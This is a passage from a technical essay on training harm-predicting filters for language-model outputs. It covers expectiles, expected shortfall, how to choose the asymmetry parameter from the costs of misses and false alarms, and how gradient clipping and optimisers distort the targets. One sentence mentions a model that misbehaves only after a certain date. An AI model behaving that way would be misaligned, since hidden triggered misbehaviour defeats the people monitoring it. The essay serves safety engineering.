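Ziegel showed that, among measures that depend only on the probability distribution of harm, only expectiles can be both coherent and elicitable. Bellini and Bignozzi (2015), in *On elicitable risk measures*, confirmed the result under weak technical conditions on the loss. On a harm scale, an expectile has both properties only if τ is at least 0.5 and below 1. Below 0.5, it is not subadditive. As τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the largest possible harm, which is a coherent measure, but Ziegel proved that no loss elicits it.

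Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues (2014) reached the same conclusion in *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*, and their argument explains where the two weights come from. A distribution is acceptable if its number is zero or below. By the coin-toss argument, mixing two acceptable distributions gives another acceptable one, and likewise for two unacceptable ones. A flat boundary must therefore separate the two groups. This boundary is the set of distributions for which the average of some fixed function, φ(x), equals zero.

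Coherence requires that multiplying every harm by a positive constant not move a distribution across the boundary, and subadditivity then requires φ to be convex. Together, these conditions make φ a straight line on each side of zero, at least as steep for positive values as for negative ones. By translation invariance, the number m for any distribution solves E[φ(x − m)] = 0. With slopes of τ above zero and 1 − τ below it, this equation is the expectile's balance condition.

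Ziegel's proof begins with harms that can take only two values. For these, coherence and the mixture property require the measure to multiply the odds of catastrophe by a constant, as an expectile does. The rest of the proof shows that this constant determines the measure for every other distribution.

*Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* gives this combination of properties as a reason to optimise a policy's expectile. But the theorem is a weaker argument than it first appears, because it covers only numbers that a network can learn alone, with a single loss, and doesn't rule out learning expected shortfall with the help of other estimates. Emmer and colleagues also report Acerbi and Székely's argument that elicitability matters for comparing forecasting methods, but not for checking whether one method's forecasts are sound.

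### Learning expected shortfall with a second predictor

The help that expected shortfall needs is a quantile. Embrechts and colleagues use the standard identity

ES = min over q of { q + E[max(0, x − q)]/(1 − α) }

The q that achieves the minimum is the quantile, and the minimum is the expected shortfall. A network trained on this loss would therefore output the quantile.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness*, solve the problem with two networks. The first learns the quantile for each input, q(s), using the standard quantile loss. The second learns from adjusted targets. On a harm scale, the target for an example with harm x is

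q(s) + max(0, x − q(s))/(1 − α)

The average of these targets is the expected shortfall, so ordinary squared error can fit it. In the running example the quantile is 1, so 999 outputs in 1,000 get a target of 1, and the output with harm 100 gets a target of 1 + 99/0.005 = 19,801. The average target is 20.8, which equals the expected shortfall.

Yu and colleagues chose the targets so that a small error in the first network's quantile estimate has only a second-order effect on the expected shortfall. With squared error, a few enormous targets can dominate the fit, so they used the Huber loss instead, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it, so as the data grow, they raise the point at which the loss becomes linear. They proved that the resulting network learns faster than the squared-error version when the data have heavy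 tails, and used it to study the effect of El Niño on extreme rainfall.

Reinforcement learning has the same complication. Luo and Delage's expectile method needed only one critic, but their expected-shortfall method needed a second critic for the quantile. The quantile critic had to learn much faster, so that the shortfall critic always worked from a nearly settled quantile. A single loss can fit both the quantile and the expected shortfall, but it is not convex, and Luo and Delage warn that the form of its gradients may make training unstable.

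Expected shortfall becomes more attractive when the aim is to reduce harm rather than predict it, because a developer can lower the policy's expected shortfall directly by minimising the expression in braces over the policy and q together. Embrechts and colleagues proved that, given a continuity condition, expected shortfall is the only coherent measure that is the minimum of an average loss whose minimiser shifts along with the harm. An expectile is the natural choice for a critic or a harm predictor, while expected shortfall has the simpler formula for a policy's overall objective.

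### The worst case behind each number

Every coherent risk measure in common use equals a mean under pessimistic probabilities. An expectile is the largest mean harm we can get by rescaling the probabilities, as long as no scaling factor is more than τ/(1 − τ) times another. The imaginary opponent in ExpectRL rescales probabilities under the same limit.

The best strategy for the pessimist uses only two factors, a large one for outcomes above the expectile and a small one for those below. In the running example, the factors are 166.1 and 0.835, and their ratio is 199. Expected shortfall has a different rule. No factor may exceed 1/(1 − α), which is 200 here, but factors may fall to zero. The two rules produce these probabilities:

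| Harm | True probability | Behind the expectile | Behind the expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.826 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.166 | 0.2 |

An expectile always keeps some weight on harmless outputs, which expected shortfall discards. *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles* (Delbaen, 2013) uses this difference to show that an expectile never exceeds the expected shortfall whose cap equals the weight ratio. With a cap of 199, the expected shortfall is 20.7 and the expectile is 16.6.

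Both caps limit how much weight a very rare harm can get. At these settings, either measure can raise the effective probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe to at most about one in 5,000. A developer who cares about such an event has to give it a very large harm score or choose a more extreme level, which the next section covers.

Exponential weighting has no such cap. Li shows that minimising R weights each example's gradient in proportion to exp(t · loss). With harm scores in place of losses and t = 0.08, an output with harm 100 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a harmless one. At harm 1,000, the ratio is about 5.5 × 10³⁴, so a single example can dominate training if the scores have no upper limit. Exponential weighting can be useful if the scores have a known upper limit and the developer wants a smooth compromise between the average and the maximum. According to Li, the solvers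 for tilted training take at most twice as much computation as ordinary ones.

### Objections to expectiles, and when to use something else

Emmer and colleagues compared the main risk measures for use in banking and preferred expected shortfall. They found too little evidence to justify replacing it with expectiles in general, but thought expectiles worth considering for specific applications. Banking regulators have since adopted expected shortfall as the standard measure of market risk. However, a bank usually calculates one number from a modelled distribution of losses, while a harm predictor has to learn a different number for every input, often from a single outcome each. Being able to train with a single loss function matters more for the harm predictor. The preference for expected shortfall in banking therefore does not settle the question for neural networks, although the specific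 objections to expectiles still need answers.

One is that an expectile depends on the whole distribution, including outcomes that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Kuzmenko, Malandii and Uryasev (2023), in *Expectile Risk Quadrangle and Applications*, rearrange the balance condition into a form that makes this visible:

m = E[x] + (2τ − 1)/(1 − τ) · E[max(0, x − m)]

The expectile is the mean plus a multiple of the average excess above the expectile itself. At τ = 0.995 the multiple is 198. If the score also gives credit for usefulness, good ordinary outputs can therefore offset bad rare ones in the expectile. In the running example, changing the score of the harmless 99% of outputs from 0 to −10 lowers the expectile from 16.6 to 8.4, although the catastrophe is as likely and as severe as before. The expected shortfall stays at 20.8.

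The remedy is to score harm separately, with zero as the lowest value. The mean then contributes only 0.109 of the 16.6. When one score must combine benefit and harm, as in many reward functions, expected shortfall is the better choice.

Expectiles are also hard to interpret. A manager or a regulator would understand "the average of the worst 0.5% of outputs" but not "the 0.995 expectile". *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) interprets them in terms of deviations. On a harm scale, the average amount by which harm exceeds the expectile is 1 − τ times the average absolute deviation from it. If a company set aside 16.6 units per output to cover harm, overruns would make up 0.5% of the total mismatch between money set aside and money needed. This interpretation is precise but still not very intuitive. A team could train with the expectile loss and report an expected shortfall,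 calculated from test results, to everyone else.

The objection about outliers is more serious, because harm scores contain mistakes. Suppose an automated judge had misread harmless outputs and given them all the scores of 100 in the running example. The correct expectile would be 0.64 instead of 16.6, so an average scoring error of only 0.1 would have raised the prediction by about 16. Delbaen shows that scoring errors can never move the expectile by more than the weight ratio times the average error, which here is 199 × 0.1 = 19.9.

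Expected shortfall is no safer, since the same mistakes raise it from 1 to 20.8. Emmer and colleagues cite work by Cont, Deguest and Scandolo showing a conflict between subadditivity and resistance to individual data points, so a coherent risk measure will be somewhat sensitive to individual data points. They also point out that in insurance, very large losses are usually real, and companies arguably measure them more accurately than small ones. This argument is weaker for a language model's outputs, because an automated judge may check an output no more thoroughly before scoring it 100 than before scoring it 1. The highest scores are worth checking before training, since there are few of them and they largely determine the result.

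If nobody can check them, a quantile is the better choice. In this example, it is 1 with or without the mistakes. A quantile is also enough when the decision depends only on how often harm crosses a fixed limit. The drawback is that a quantile does not depend on the size of losses beyond its level, whether they are mistakes or real catastrophes.

Exponential weighting with a negative t can also suppress outliers. Li describes a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, with 100 simulated annotators, 80 of whom chose labels at random. Giving less weight to annotators with high losses worked as well as knowing in advance who was reliable. In another test, on data with both wrong labels and a rare class, the method used a negative t for examples within each group and a positive t across groups, and it beat the alternatives the researchers tried. Something similar might help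 with harm scores, provided real catastrophes form a recognisable group. A lone catastrophe among ordinary outputs would look like an error, and the negative t would suppress it.

The remaining objection to expectiles concerns harms that rise and fall together. These harms offer no diversification, so the risk measure of their total should equal the sum of their separate measures. Expected shortfall and quantiles have this property, called comonotonic additivity, but expectiles do not. Suppose 10% of cases are failures that each cause a harm of 1, and the worst 1% of those failures (0.1% of all cases) cause an extra harm of 5 elsewhere. At τ = 0.995, the separate expectiles are 0.96 and 0.83, which sum to 1.79, but the expectile of the total harm is only 1.08. Someone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the risks partly cancel out, even though the second harm occurs only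 on top of the first.

The discrepancy disappears when one harm is always a fixed multiple of the other. The sum of the separate expectiles is never too low, so a developer can still use it as an upper bound. The discrepancy hardly arises for a filter that judges individual outputs by their total harm. It matters much more when many copies of one model run at once, because a shared flaw can make them all fail together to different degrees. Expected shortfall is the better measure there because it doesn't lower the combined risk estimate for diversification that does not exist.

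## Setting the asymmetry parameter: false alarms against misses

The asymmetry parameter τ sets how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss. When the labels are yes-or-no and we know how bad each kind of mistake is, a short formula gives the right value of τ. For rare catastrophes, this value is usually far closer to 1 than the values used in published experiments.

### The threshold that τ implies

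With yes-or-no labels, an expectile multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the weight ratio. If p is the probability of catastrophe given what the filter can see, solving for the expectile e gives

e = τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p))

Suppose the filter flags an output when e exceeds one half, which happens when τp > (1 − τ)(1 − p). Expanding the right side to 1 − τ − p + τp and cancelling τp from both sides leaves p > 1 − τ. A filter trained at τ = 0.99 therefore flags any output with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe.

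The table shows what different values of τ do to a risk of one in 10,000:

| τ | Weight ratio | Flags when p exceeds | Expectile for p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.0001 | 0.5 |

Levels of 0.7 to 0.9, common in reinforcement learning, leave the prediction for an event this rare close to zero. They were usually chosen for other purposes. In *Edge Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, Sinigaglia, Turcato and colleagues (2024) used the loss to stop a critic from overestimating reward, so that one critic could replace two. They found τ hard to interpret and specified two weights instead, counting overestimates of reward twice as heavily as underestimates. On a harm scale, this corresponds to τ = 2/3, which would turn a risk of one in 10,000 into a prediction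 of two in 10,000. They also found that too strong an asymmetry could be as damaging as the overestimation it was meant to correct. That finding matters for a critic, because its errors feed back into its own training targets, but it is of little help in choosing τ for a separate harm predictor.

### A million inputs

Suppose a filter screens a million outputs. For 989,000 of them the probability of catastrophe is 0.0001, for 10,000 it is 0.01, and for 1,000 it is 0.3. On average the three groups contain 99, 100 and 300 catastrophes. If the network has learned the expectile exactly and flags outputs above one half, the results are:

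| τ | Outputs flagged | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 499 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 700 | 199 |
| 0.995 | 11,000 | 10,600 | 99 |
| 0.99995 | 1,000,000 | 999,501 | 0 |

The first 1,000 flags include a little over two false alarms for each catastrophe caught. The next 10,000 include 99 for each, and the remaining 989,000 include 9,999. The best row depends entirely on how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional catastrophe caught.

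Any τ between 0.7 and 0.99 would produce the same flags as 0.9, and any τ between 0.99 and 0.9999 would produce the same flags as 0.995. Real risks are spread more smoothly than this, but the example shows that the weight ratio is a better guide than τ. Raising τ from 0.99 to 0.9999 changes it by less than 0.01 but makes a miss count about 100 times as much relative to a false alarm.

About a fifth of the catastrophes come from the group that looks safest, because the group is so large. No choice of τ can catch them without flagging everything. Catching them selectively would take a better predictor that could find the riskier outputs within the group.

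### From costs to τ

The standard treatment of unequal error costs is Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan's rule is to choose whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Let M be the extra cost of missing a catastrophe instead of catching it, and F the extra cost of flagging a harmless output instead of letting it through. Flagging is better when p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, which means when

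p > F/(F + M)

Setting this threshold equal to 1 − τ gives τ = M/(M + F). The weight ratio is simply M/F.

The costs of a false alarm and a miss are each the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one, so the team needs to consider all four outcomes. Suppose a human review costs $5 and always stops a catastrophe that would have cost $100,000. Reviewing a harmless output costs $5 and letting it through costs nothing, so the false alarm cost is $5. Letting a catastrophic output through costs $100,000 and reviewing it costs $5, so the miss cost, M, is $99,995. The ratio of M to the false alarm cost is 19,999, which gives a τ of 0.99995.

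In the million-input example, that means reviewing every output, which is the cheapest of the four policies. It costs $5 million, compared with about $9.9 million at τ = 0.995, $19.9 million at τ = 0.9 and $49.9 million with no flags. This result depends on how many catastrophes the reviewers stop. If they stopped only half of those they saw, M would fall to $49,995 and τ to 0.9999, and reviewing the safest group would only just break even. If the company had enough staff for only 11,000 reviews, it should review the 11,000 riskiest outputs, whatever the cost ratio.

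With yes-or-no labels, a prediction between 0 and 1 can only be too low for a catastrophe and too high for a harmless output, so the expectile loss gives every catastrophe weight τ and every harmless output weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.995, this is equivalent to putting 199 copies of each catastrophe into the training data. Elkan proves the matching result for resampling, that multiplying the number of harmless examples by 0.005/0.995, or 1/199, makes an alarm threshold of one half act like a threshold of 0.005.

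A developer can therefore put the cost ratio into the loss, the mix of training examples or the alarm threshold. In principle, a network trained at τ = 0.5 gives the same flags as one trained at a higher τ if its threshold is set to 1 minus that higher τ. Applying the ratio in more than one place can make the filter flag too many outputs. If a filter trained at τ = 0.995 also has its alarm threshold lowered to 0.005, it flags every output with a risk above about one in 40,000, which in the example means all of them.

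### Pricing graded harm

With graded scores, τ compares units of harm instead of numbers of cases. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, illustrate this with an investor who can pay a fixed price for an uncertain return. Tax takes part of any profit, and a deduction gives back part of any loss, so a dollar of profit and a dollar of loss have different values after tax. The investor should buy exactly when a certain expectile of the return exceeds the price. If the tax rate on profits is 50% and losses are not deductible, a dollar of profit is worth half as much as a dollar of loss, so τ should be 1/3.

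The same reasoning works for a filter that must either block an output or let it through. Suppose that blocking costs θ, measured in units of harm, because the user loses a useful answer. If the output's harm x is above θ, letting it through does x − θ units of avoidable damage. If x is below θ, blocking wastes θ − x units. Give each avoidable unit the price a and each wasted unit the price b. Blocking is better when

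a · E[max(0, x − θ)] > b · E[max(0, θ − x)]

When the two sides are equal, θ satisfies the balance condition for the expectile at τ = a/(a + b). The filter should therefore block when that expectile exceeds θ.

For example, suppose an output has a 10% chance of causing 10 units of harm and otherwise causes none, and θ is 3. Letting it through does 0.7 units of avoidable damage on average, and blocking it wastes 2.7 units. Blocking is right if one unit of avoidable damage counts as much as more than about 3.9 wasted units. Setting τ to 0.9 makes it count as much as 9, and the filter blocks the output because its expectile is 5, which is above θ. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is 1, which is below θ, so the filter lets the output through.

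If the scores already measure the full harm of each outcome, overprediction and underprediction should be weighted equally (τ = 0.5), and the right predictor is the ordinary mean. In the review example, a network that predicts average harm in dollars should send an output to review when its prediction exceeds $5. This happens when p is above 0.00005, the same rule that τ = 0.99995 produces with yes-or-no labels. A team that combined dollar scores with τ = 0.99995 would count the severity of a catastrophe twice, and would review outputs with a risk as low as one in 400 million. With graded scores, a τ above 0.5 needs a separate justification, such as irreversible damage that the scale understates.

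Ehm and colleagues show that the loss can be read as a sum of decision penalties like those above, over every possible value of θ with equal weight, so squaring the error need not mean assuming that an error twice as large is four times as bad. If the true harm is 10 and the prediction is 4, the filter wrongly lets the output through whenever θ is between 4 and 10. Adding up the penalty, 10 − θ, over that range gives 18, which is half of 6². One predictor can therefore serve several products that block at different levels, provided they all weigh misses against false alarms in the same ratio.

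This argument applies only to all-or-nothing decisions. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) considers people who choose an amount of protection, pay C per unit for it, and lose L for each unit of harm it does not cover. Their best forecast is the quantile at level (L − C)/L. For example, a company may have to decide how much money to reserve for incidents. If an uncovered dollar of harm costs it 200 times as much as holding a dollar in reserve, it should plan for the 0.995 quantile, not the expectile at τ = 0.995.

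Some teams may already have a target quantile, and can choose τ so that the expectile equals it. Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2022) show in *Extreme expectile estimation for short-tailed data* that the required τ depends on the shape of the tail. To match the 99% quantile, τ has to be about 0.99 for a heavy tail in which the chance of exceeding a level falls fourfold each time the level doubles, 0.9985 for a normal distribution, as given earlier, and about 0.9999 for harms spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The corresponding weight ratios run from 99 to nearly 10,000, so a conversion that assumes the wrong tail can be badly off.

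### Choosing a value and checking it

A sensible order is to estimate how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, convert that ratio to τ, compare τ with the base rate, and then try nearby values on held-out data (labelled examples not used in training).

Few people can put a dollar figure on a catastrophe, but they may find it easier to say how many harmless outputs they would accept reviewing to stop one catastrophic output. If the answer is N, the weight ratio is N and τ is N/(N + 1).

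A network that has learned nothing about individual outputs gives all of them the base rate, which is about 0.0005 in the million-input example. It flags nothing if τ is below 0.9995 and everything if τ is above it. The filter therefore flags only outputs that look unusually dangerous when τ is below that point, and passes only those that look unusually safe when τ is above it. With the higher setting, the team needs a plan for the large number of flags that a weak predictor would produce. High values of τ also bring more noise. In *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, the bound on the squared error of an expectile estimated from a sample grows with the square of the weight ratio.

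For the sweep, the team trains a network at each candidate τ, counts misses and false alarms on the held-out data, and calculates their total cost, using the same cost per miss and per false alarm every time. It should choose τ by this total rather than by the lowest expectile loss. For a risk of one in 10,000, the lowest achievable loss is 0.00005 at τ = 0.5, about 0.0001 at τ = 0.99 and about 0.00001 at τ = 0.99999, and it keeps falling towards zero as τ approaches 1. A search for the lowest loss would therefore settle on the most extreme value available. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) reports the same difficulty with two other asymmetric losses, and no known general recommendation for setting their parameters. Here, the two costs provide a way to set τ, at least when someone can state them.

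The held-out set also has to contain enough catastrophes. In a sample of 10,000 outputs from the example, the filter would miss on average two catastrophes at τ = 0.9 and one at τ = 0.995, so chance could easily reverse that order.

Graded scores also allow a check that doesn't require weighing false alarms against misses. *Expectile-based hydrological modelling for uncertainty estimation* (2022) describes an expectile as a quantile based on distance instead of frequency, so at τ = 0.995, overestimates should make up 99.5% of the total absolute error on held-out data. If they make up only 90%, the network's predictions are too low overall.

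### Costs that are uncertain or differ between cases

When the harm of a miss is uncertain, the high estimates should dominate. Suppose a team thinks a miss is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. Expected harm depends on the average of the two ratios, 5,050, which gives τ = 0.9998. Averaging the two values of τ instead would give 0.995, which corresponds to a ratio of only 199.

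Another response is to test how much the choice of cost ratio changes the results. *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions* (2017) predicted resale prices for cars using a squared loss that weighted the two directions of error differently. It tested ten levels of asymmetry because the costs of errors were imprecise and depended on the decision maker. At some of these levels, overestimates were five or ten times as costly as underestimates. For a harm filter, the levels would have to span several powers of ten. In the million-input example, a team that knew only that the cost ratio was between 200 and 5,000 would get the same flags across that whole range.

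The loss tolerates some error in τ. With yes-or-no labels, Ehm and colleagues' result implies that the loss covers a range of cost ratios, one for each alarm threshold. At a threshold of k, the cost ratio is the weight ratio times (1 − k)/k. For τ = 0.995, thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 correspond to cost ratios from about 1,800 down to 22. If a team revises its cost estimate within that range, it can move the alarm threshold and stay in the region that training emphasised. Ordinary squared error on yes-or-no labels, known as the Brier score, weights every probability threshold between 0 and 1 equally, so only 1% of its weight falls on thresholds below 0.01, where most decisions about rare catastrophes lie.

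Costs can also differ from case to case. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while approving it earns 2% of the amount. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, while approving it loses the whole amount. For a $100 payment, the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud exceeds 15.5%, which corresponds to τ = 0.845. For a $10,000 payment, the threshold falls to 2.1% and τ rises to 0.979.

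A filter for a general-purpose chatbot has to handle a much wider range of severity, from phishing emails to weapons. One τ with yes-or-no labels treats all of these as equally bad. The developer can instead weight each training example by its own costs, or use graded scores that reflect severity. Either way, someone has to estimate the cost of a new case as well as its probability. Elkan (2001) made this point in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare*, while announcing a method for learning both.

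### When the base rate changes

If catastrophes become more common but each does the same harm, τ should stay the same, but the network's estimate of p will be out of date. Elkan gives a formula for correcting it. In terms of odds, the formula multiplies the odds for each output by the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones. The odds of the expectile need the same correction, so the developer can adjust the filter's predictions without retraining it.

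The correction can be large. If the odds of catastrophe rise 100-fold in the million-input example, the risk in the safest group goes from 0.0001 to 0.0099. A filter at τ = 0.995 has a threshold of 0.005, so it should now flag that group. Without the correction, it would keep letting the group through and miss about 9,400 catastrophes per million outputs instead of 99.

Elkan's formula assumes that only the proportions of catastrophic and harmless cases have changed, and that the cases within each class still look like earlier ones. A model that misbehaves only after a certain date, as in Hilton's example, would violate this assumption.

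The same formula applies when the training data contain more catastrophes than real use does, which is likely if a red team collected the data. Suppose catastrophes are half of the training examples but only one in 2,000 real outputs. That mix alone has the effect of a weight ratio of 1,999. Training at τ = 0.995 would raise the effective ratio to about 400,000. To get the intended ratio of 199, the developer would have to set τ to about 0.09, which favours the harmless examples. Anyone who publishes or copies a value of τ should therefore also state the base rate in the training data.

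### Changing τ during training or between inputs

τ can change during training, but its final value determines what a fully trained network predicts. Sinigaglia and colleagues describe a schedule that gradually makes their two weights equal, so that the critic ends up learning the ordinary mean. They wanted the asymmetry only to offset errors early in training. A harm predictor would need the reverse, perhaps starting near 0.5 and ending at the value chosen to balance false alarms against misses. Sinigaglia and colleagues did not test this case.

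Clavier and colleagues automated the choice of τ for their pessimistic critic. Their AutoExpectRL picks a level for each training episode using a bandit algorithm, which tries several options and increasingly selects the ones that produce better results. This avoids a separate search when the aim is a good average score. It is a poor way to set τ for rare harm, because a catastrophe that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would hardly ever influence the choice, and the bandit would settle on the level that works best in episodes without one.

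Different inputs can also have different values of τ. *Reframing Video Inverse Tone Mapping as Blind Posterior Inference* restores brightness that a video has lost, and it penalises errors on the bright side up to twice as heavily as errors on the dark side. The full asymmetry applies only where overexposure has wiped out the original brightness, and the two weights are equal where the brightness is still visible. The paper argues that a single compromise τ would suit neither kind of region. Adding the asymmetric loss moved the average brightness error closer to zero under all six ways of producing the input video, for example from 0.025 to 0.013 under one of them. The two-to-one ratio came from tests on validation data, because the paper's theory did not supply it.

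In that work the asymmetry corrects a bias, so it should be applied where the bias occurs. In a harm filter the asymmetry represents how serious each kind of mistake is. Uncertainty alone is no reason to vary it, because the expectile already moves further from the mean when the possible harms are more spread out. A better reason to vary τ is that mistakes are more serious in some settings than in others, as when the same filter serves both a children's homework tool and a chemistry laboratory.

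## Gradients, batches and learning rates under strong asymmetry

Realistic penalties for catastrophes lead to values of τ such as 0.9999, and networks are hard to train with them. Nearly every example pushes the prediction down slightly, while one in thousands pushes it up hard. Several common training tools are designed to damp occasional large pushes, so they can remove the signal that the developer raised τ to amplify.

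Most of the calculations below use the same example. A network gives every output in a group the same prediction, m, because it cannot distinguish between them. Each output is labeled 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, one in 10,000 is catastrophic, and τ = 0.9999. The weight ratio of 9,999 cancels the 9,999-to-1 odds against catastrophe, so the expected loss is lowest at m = 0.5.

### The gradient and curvature of one prediction

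For one example with harm x, the derivative of the loss with respect to m is

−2τ · (x − m) when the prediction is too low

2(1 − τ) · (m − x) when the prediction is too high

The curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as m moves, jumps between 2τ and 2(1 − τ) at m = x. Averaging over all examples gives

A″(m) = 2τ · P(x > m) + 2(1 − τ) · P(x < m)

*Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* proves that, for τ above 0.5, the second derivative of the average loss with respect to the prediction always lies between 2(1 − τ) and 2τ. Because the lower limit is above zero, the average loss is convex in the prediction, with no flat stretches.

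The average loss can be nearly flat around the correct prediction. At τ = 0.9999 and a correct prediction of 0.5, its curvature is 2 × 0.9999 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999, or about 0.0004. At τ = 0.5 the curvature is 1, or 2,500 times larger. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step of gradient descent on the full average closes half of the remaining gap to the correct prediction when τ = 0.5. When τ = 0.9999, each step closes only 0.02% of the gap, so closing half of it takes about 3,500 steps.

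Multiplying the learning rate by 2,500 would fix this if the network made only one prediction, but it also handles outputs that are certainly harmful. While its predictions for those outputs are too low, the curvature is about 2, so any learning rate above 1 would make the predictions overshoot by more than their original error. A problem with such a wide range of curvatures is called badly conditioned. Because the whole network shares one learning rate, a rate low enough to be safe for the certainly harmful outputs makes learning very slow for the rare cases.

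The loss is convex in the prediction but not in the network's weights. Suppose a network predicts by multiplying two weights together, and the right answer is 1. The loss is zero when both weights are 1 or both are −1, but it is τ at the midpoint, where both are 0. A convex function cannot rise between two minima like this. Lin and colleagues addressed this problem in their genetics work, even though their network was small and τ was no higher than 0.9. They drew sets of starting weights at random between −1 and 1, ran each for a few steps, and trained in full only from the one with the lowest loss.

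### How many examples an estimate needs

*Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* gives a limit on how wrong an expectile estimated from n independent examples can be. (Its main subject is a policy-gradient algorithm, which comes later.) The mean squared error is at most

(weight ratio)² · E[(x − e)²] / n

where e is the true expectile. At τ = 0.99 the squared weight ratio is 9,801, against 1 for the ordinary mean. Taken at face value, that means thousands of times more data.

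In the running case, the bound would require 10 billion examples to guarantee a typical error of 0.05, but it is an upper bound, and the true error can be far smaller. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that no method can improve on the rate at which the error shrinks as n grows, but notes that the same cannot be said of the dependence on τ.

The standard large-sample formula for this kind of estimate gives a much better answer. The typical error is the root-mean-square gradient divided by the curvature and by √n. At m = 0.5, a catastrophe has a gradient of about −1 and a probability of 0.0001, so the root-mean-square gradient is about 0.01. Dividing by the curvature, 0.0004, gives 25, so the typical error is 25/√n. Reducing the error to 0.05 therefore takes 250,000 examples, 40,000 times fewer than the bound implies.

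Those 250,000 examples contain about 25 catastrophes. When the correct prediction is 0.5, the typical error is about 0.25 divided by the square root of the number of catastrophes, so adding only harmless examples barely helps. The 250,000 examples are also for a single group of outputs, and a useful filter has to learn different predictions for many groups, although similar groups can share evidence.

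### Batches without a catastrophe

About one in 40 batches of 256 random examples contains at least one catastrophe. In the other 39, every example is harmless, and the average gradient at m = 0.5 is 0.0001, which moves the prediction down. A catastrophe changes the batch's average gradient to about −0.0038, which moves the prediction up 38 times as strongly.

The upward and downward updates balance in the long run, but the prediction never settles. With a constant learning rate of 5, it rises by about 0.019 in a batch with a catastrophe and falls by about 0.0005 in each of the others, so it traces a sawtooth around 0.5 with a typical error of roughly 0.05. Quadrupling the rate would double that error. Cutting the rate to a quarter would halve the error, but the prediction would take four times as long to recover from a bad start, which already takes hundreds of batches at a rate of 5.

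### How gradient clipping changes the target

Developers use gradient clipping to cap the size of the gradient, because a few very large gradients can ruin a training run. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) defines clipping as multiplying a gradient g by the smaller of 1 and c/‖g‖, where c is the cap and ‖g‖ is the gradient's length.

Clipping the average gradient over all the data changes the step size but not the direction. Clipping gradients from random examples can also shift the point where training settles, because at the best prediction the individual gradients cancel only if each keeps its full size. Koloskova and colleagues prove that, when the gradients are asymmetric, clipped training may stop short of the optimum however small the learning rate is. The remaining slope of the true loss can be as large as the smaller of σ and σ²/c, up to a constant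 factor, where σ² is the variance of the gradients and c is the clipping threshold.

An expectile at τ = 0.9999 is about as asymmetric as gradients get. Suppose the program caps each example's gradient at 0.1. A catastrophe's gradient would be about −1 at m = 0.5, and the cap cuts it to −0.1. Harmless examples have gradients of 0.0002 · m, far below the cap. The pushes now balance when

0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.9999 × 0.0002 × m

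which gives m = 0.05. Clipping has moved the target from 0.5 to a tenth of that, and a filter that flags outputs above one half would let the whole group through. The slope of the true loss at 0.05 is only about 0.0002 in size, which would look like successful convergence in most training runs. Here it corresponds to an error of 0.45, because the curvature is so small.

More often, the program clips the average gradient of each batch. This lowers the target less, because averaging over 256 examples has already shrunk the catastrophic example's contribution. But a cap of 0.001 on the batch gradient would still lower the target to about 0.13.

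Adaptive caps can be worse. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) analyses a cap set at a quantile of the gradient sizes. In its example, a minority of cases pull the answer towards −r and the majority pull it towards 0. If the cap equals the majority's gradient size, training that starts at or above 0 settles at 0, as it would without the minority. In the running case, a cap at the 99th percentile would make a catastrophe's gradient no larger than a harmless example's, and the prediction would fall to zero.

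The usual justification for clipping is that very large gradients are mostly noise. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) recommends clipping each example's gradient separately for this reason when the noise has heavy tails. Its proof requires a cap that grows during training, but a constant cap seemed to work better in its experiments. For a rare-harm predictor, the large gradients come from the catastrophic examples, so the growing cap is safer.

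One of two proposed corrections, from *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020), is to add random noise to each gradient before clipping it. This makes the distribution more symmetric and reduces the bias, but it slows learning. The slowdown is too large here, because noise large enough to offset the bias from clipping a gradient of 1 at 0.1 would raise the number of examples required from 250,000 to billions.

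*U-Clip* (2023) is a better fit. It stores whatever the cap cuts off and adds it to the next gradient. A catastrophe's gradient of −1 is then applied over about ten steps of −0.1 each. Catastrophes are on average 10,000 examples apart, so the stored remainder is used up before the next one. The method needs memory for one extra number per weight.

These figures don't directly give a safe cap, because real programs clip the gradient over all the network's weights, and the size of that gradient also depends on how strongly each weight affects the prediction. A practical test is to check which examples the cap affects, and the cap is too low if most of them are catastrophes.

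### Adam and other adaptive optimisers

Most large networks are trained with Adam or a similar optimizer instead of plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the step. The settings β1 and β2 control how far back these averages reach. The division cancels the overall scale of the loss, so a curvature of 0.0004 does not by itself slow Adam down.

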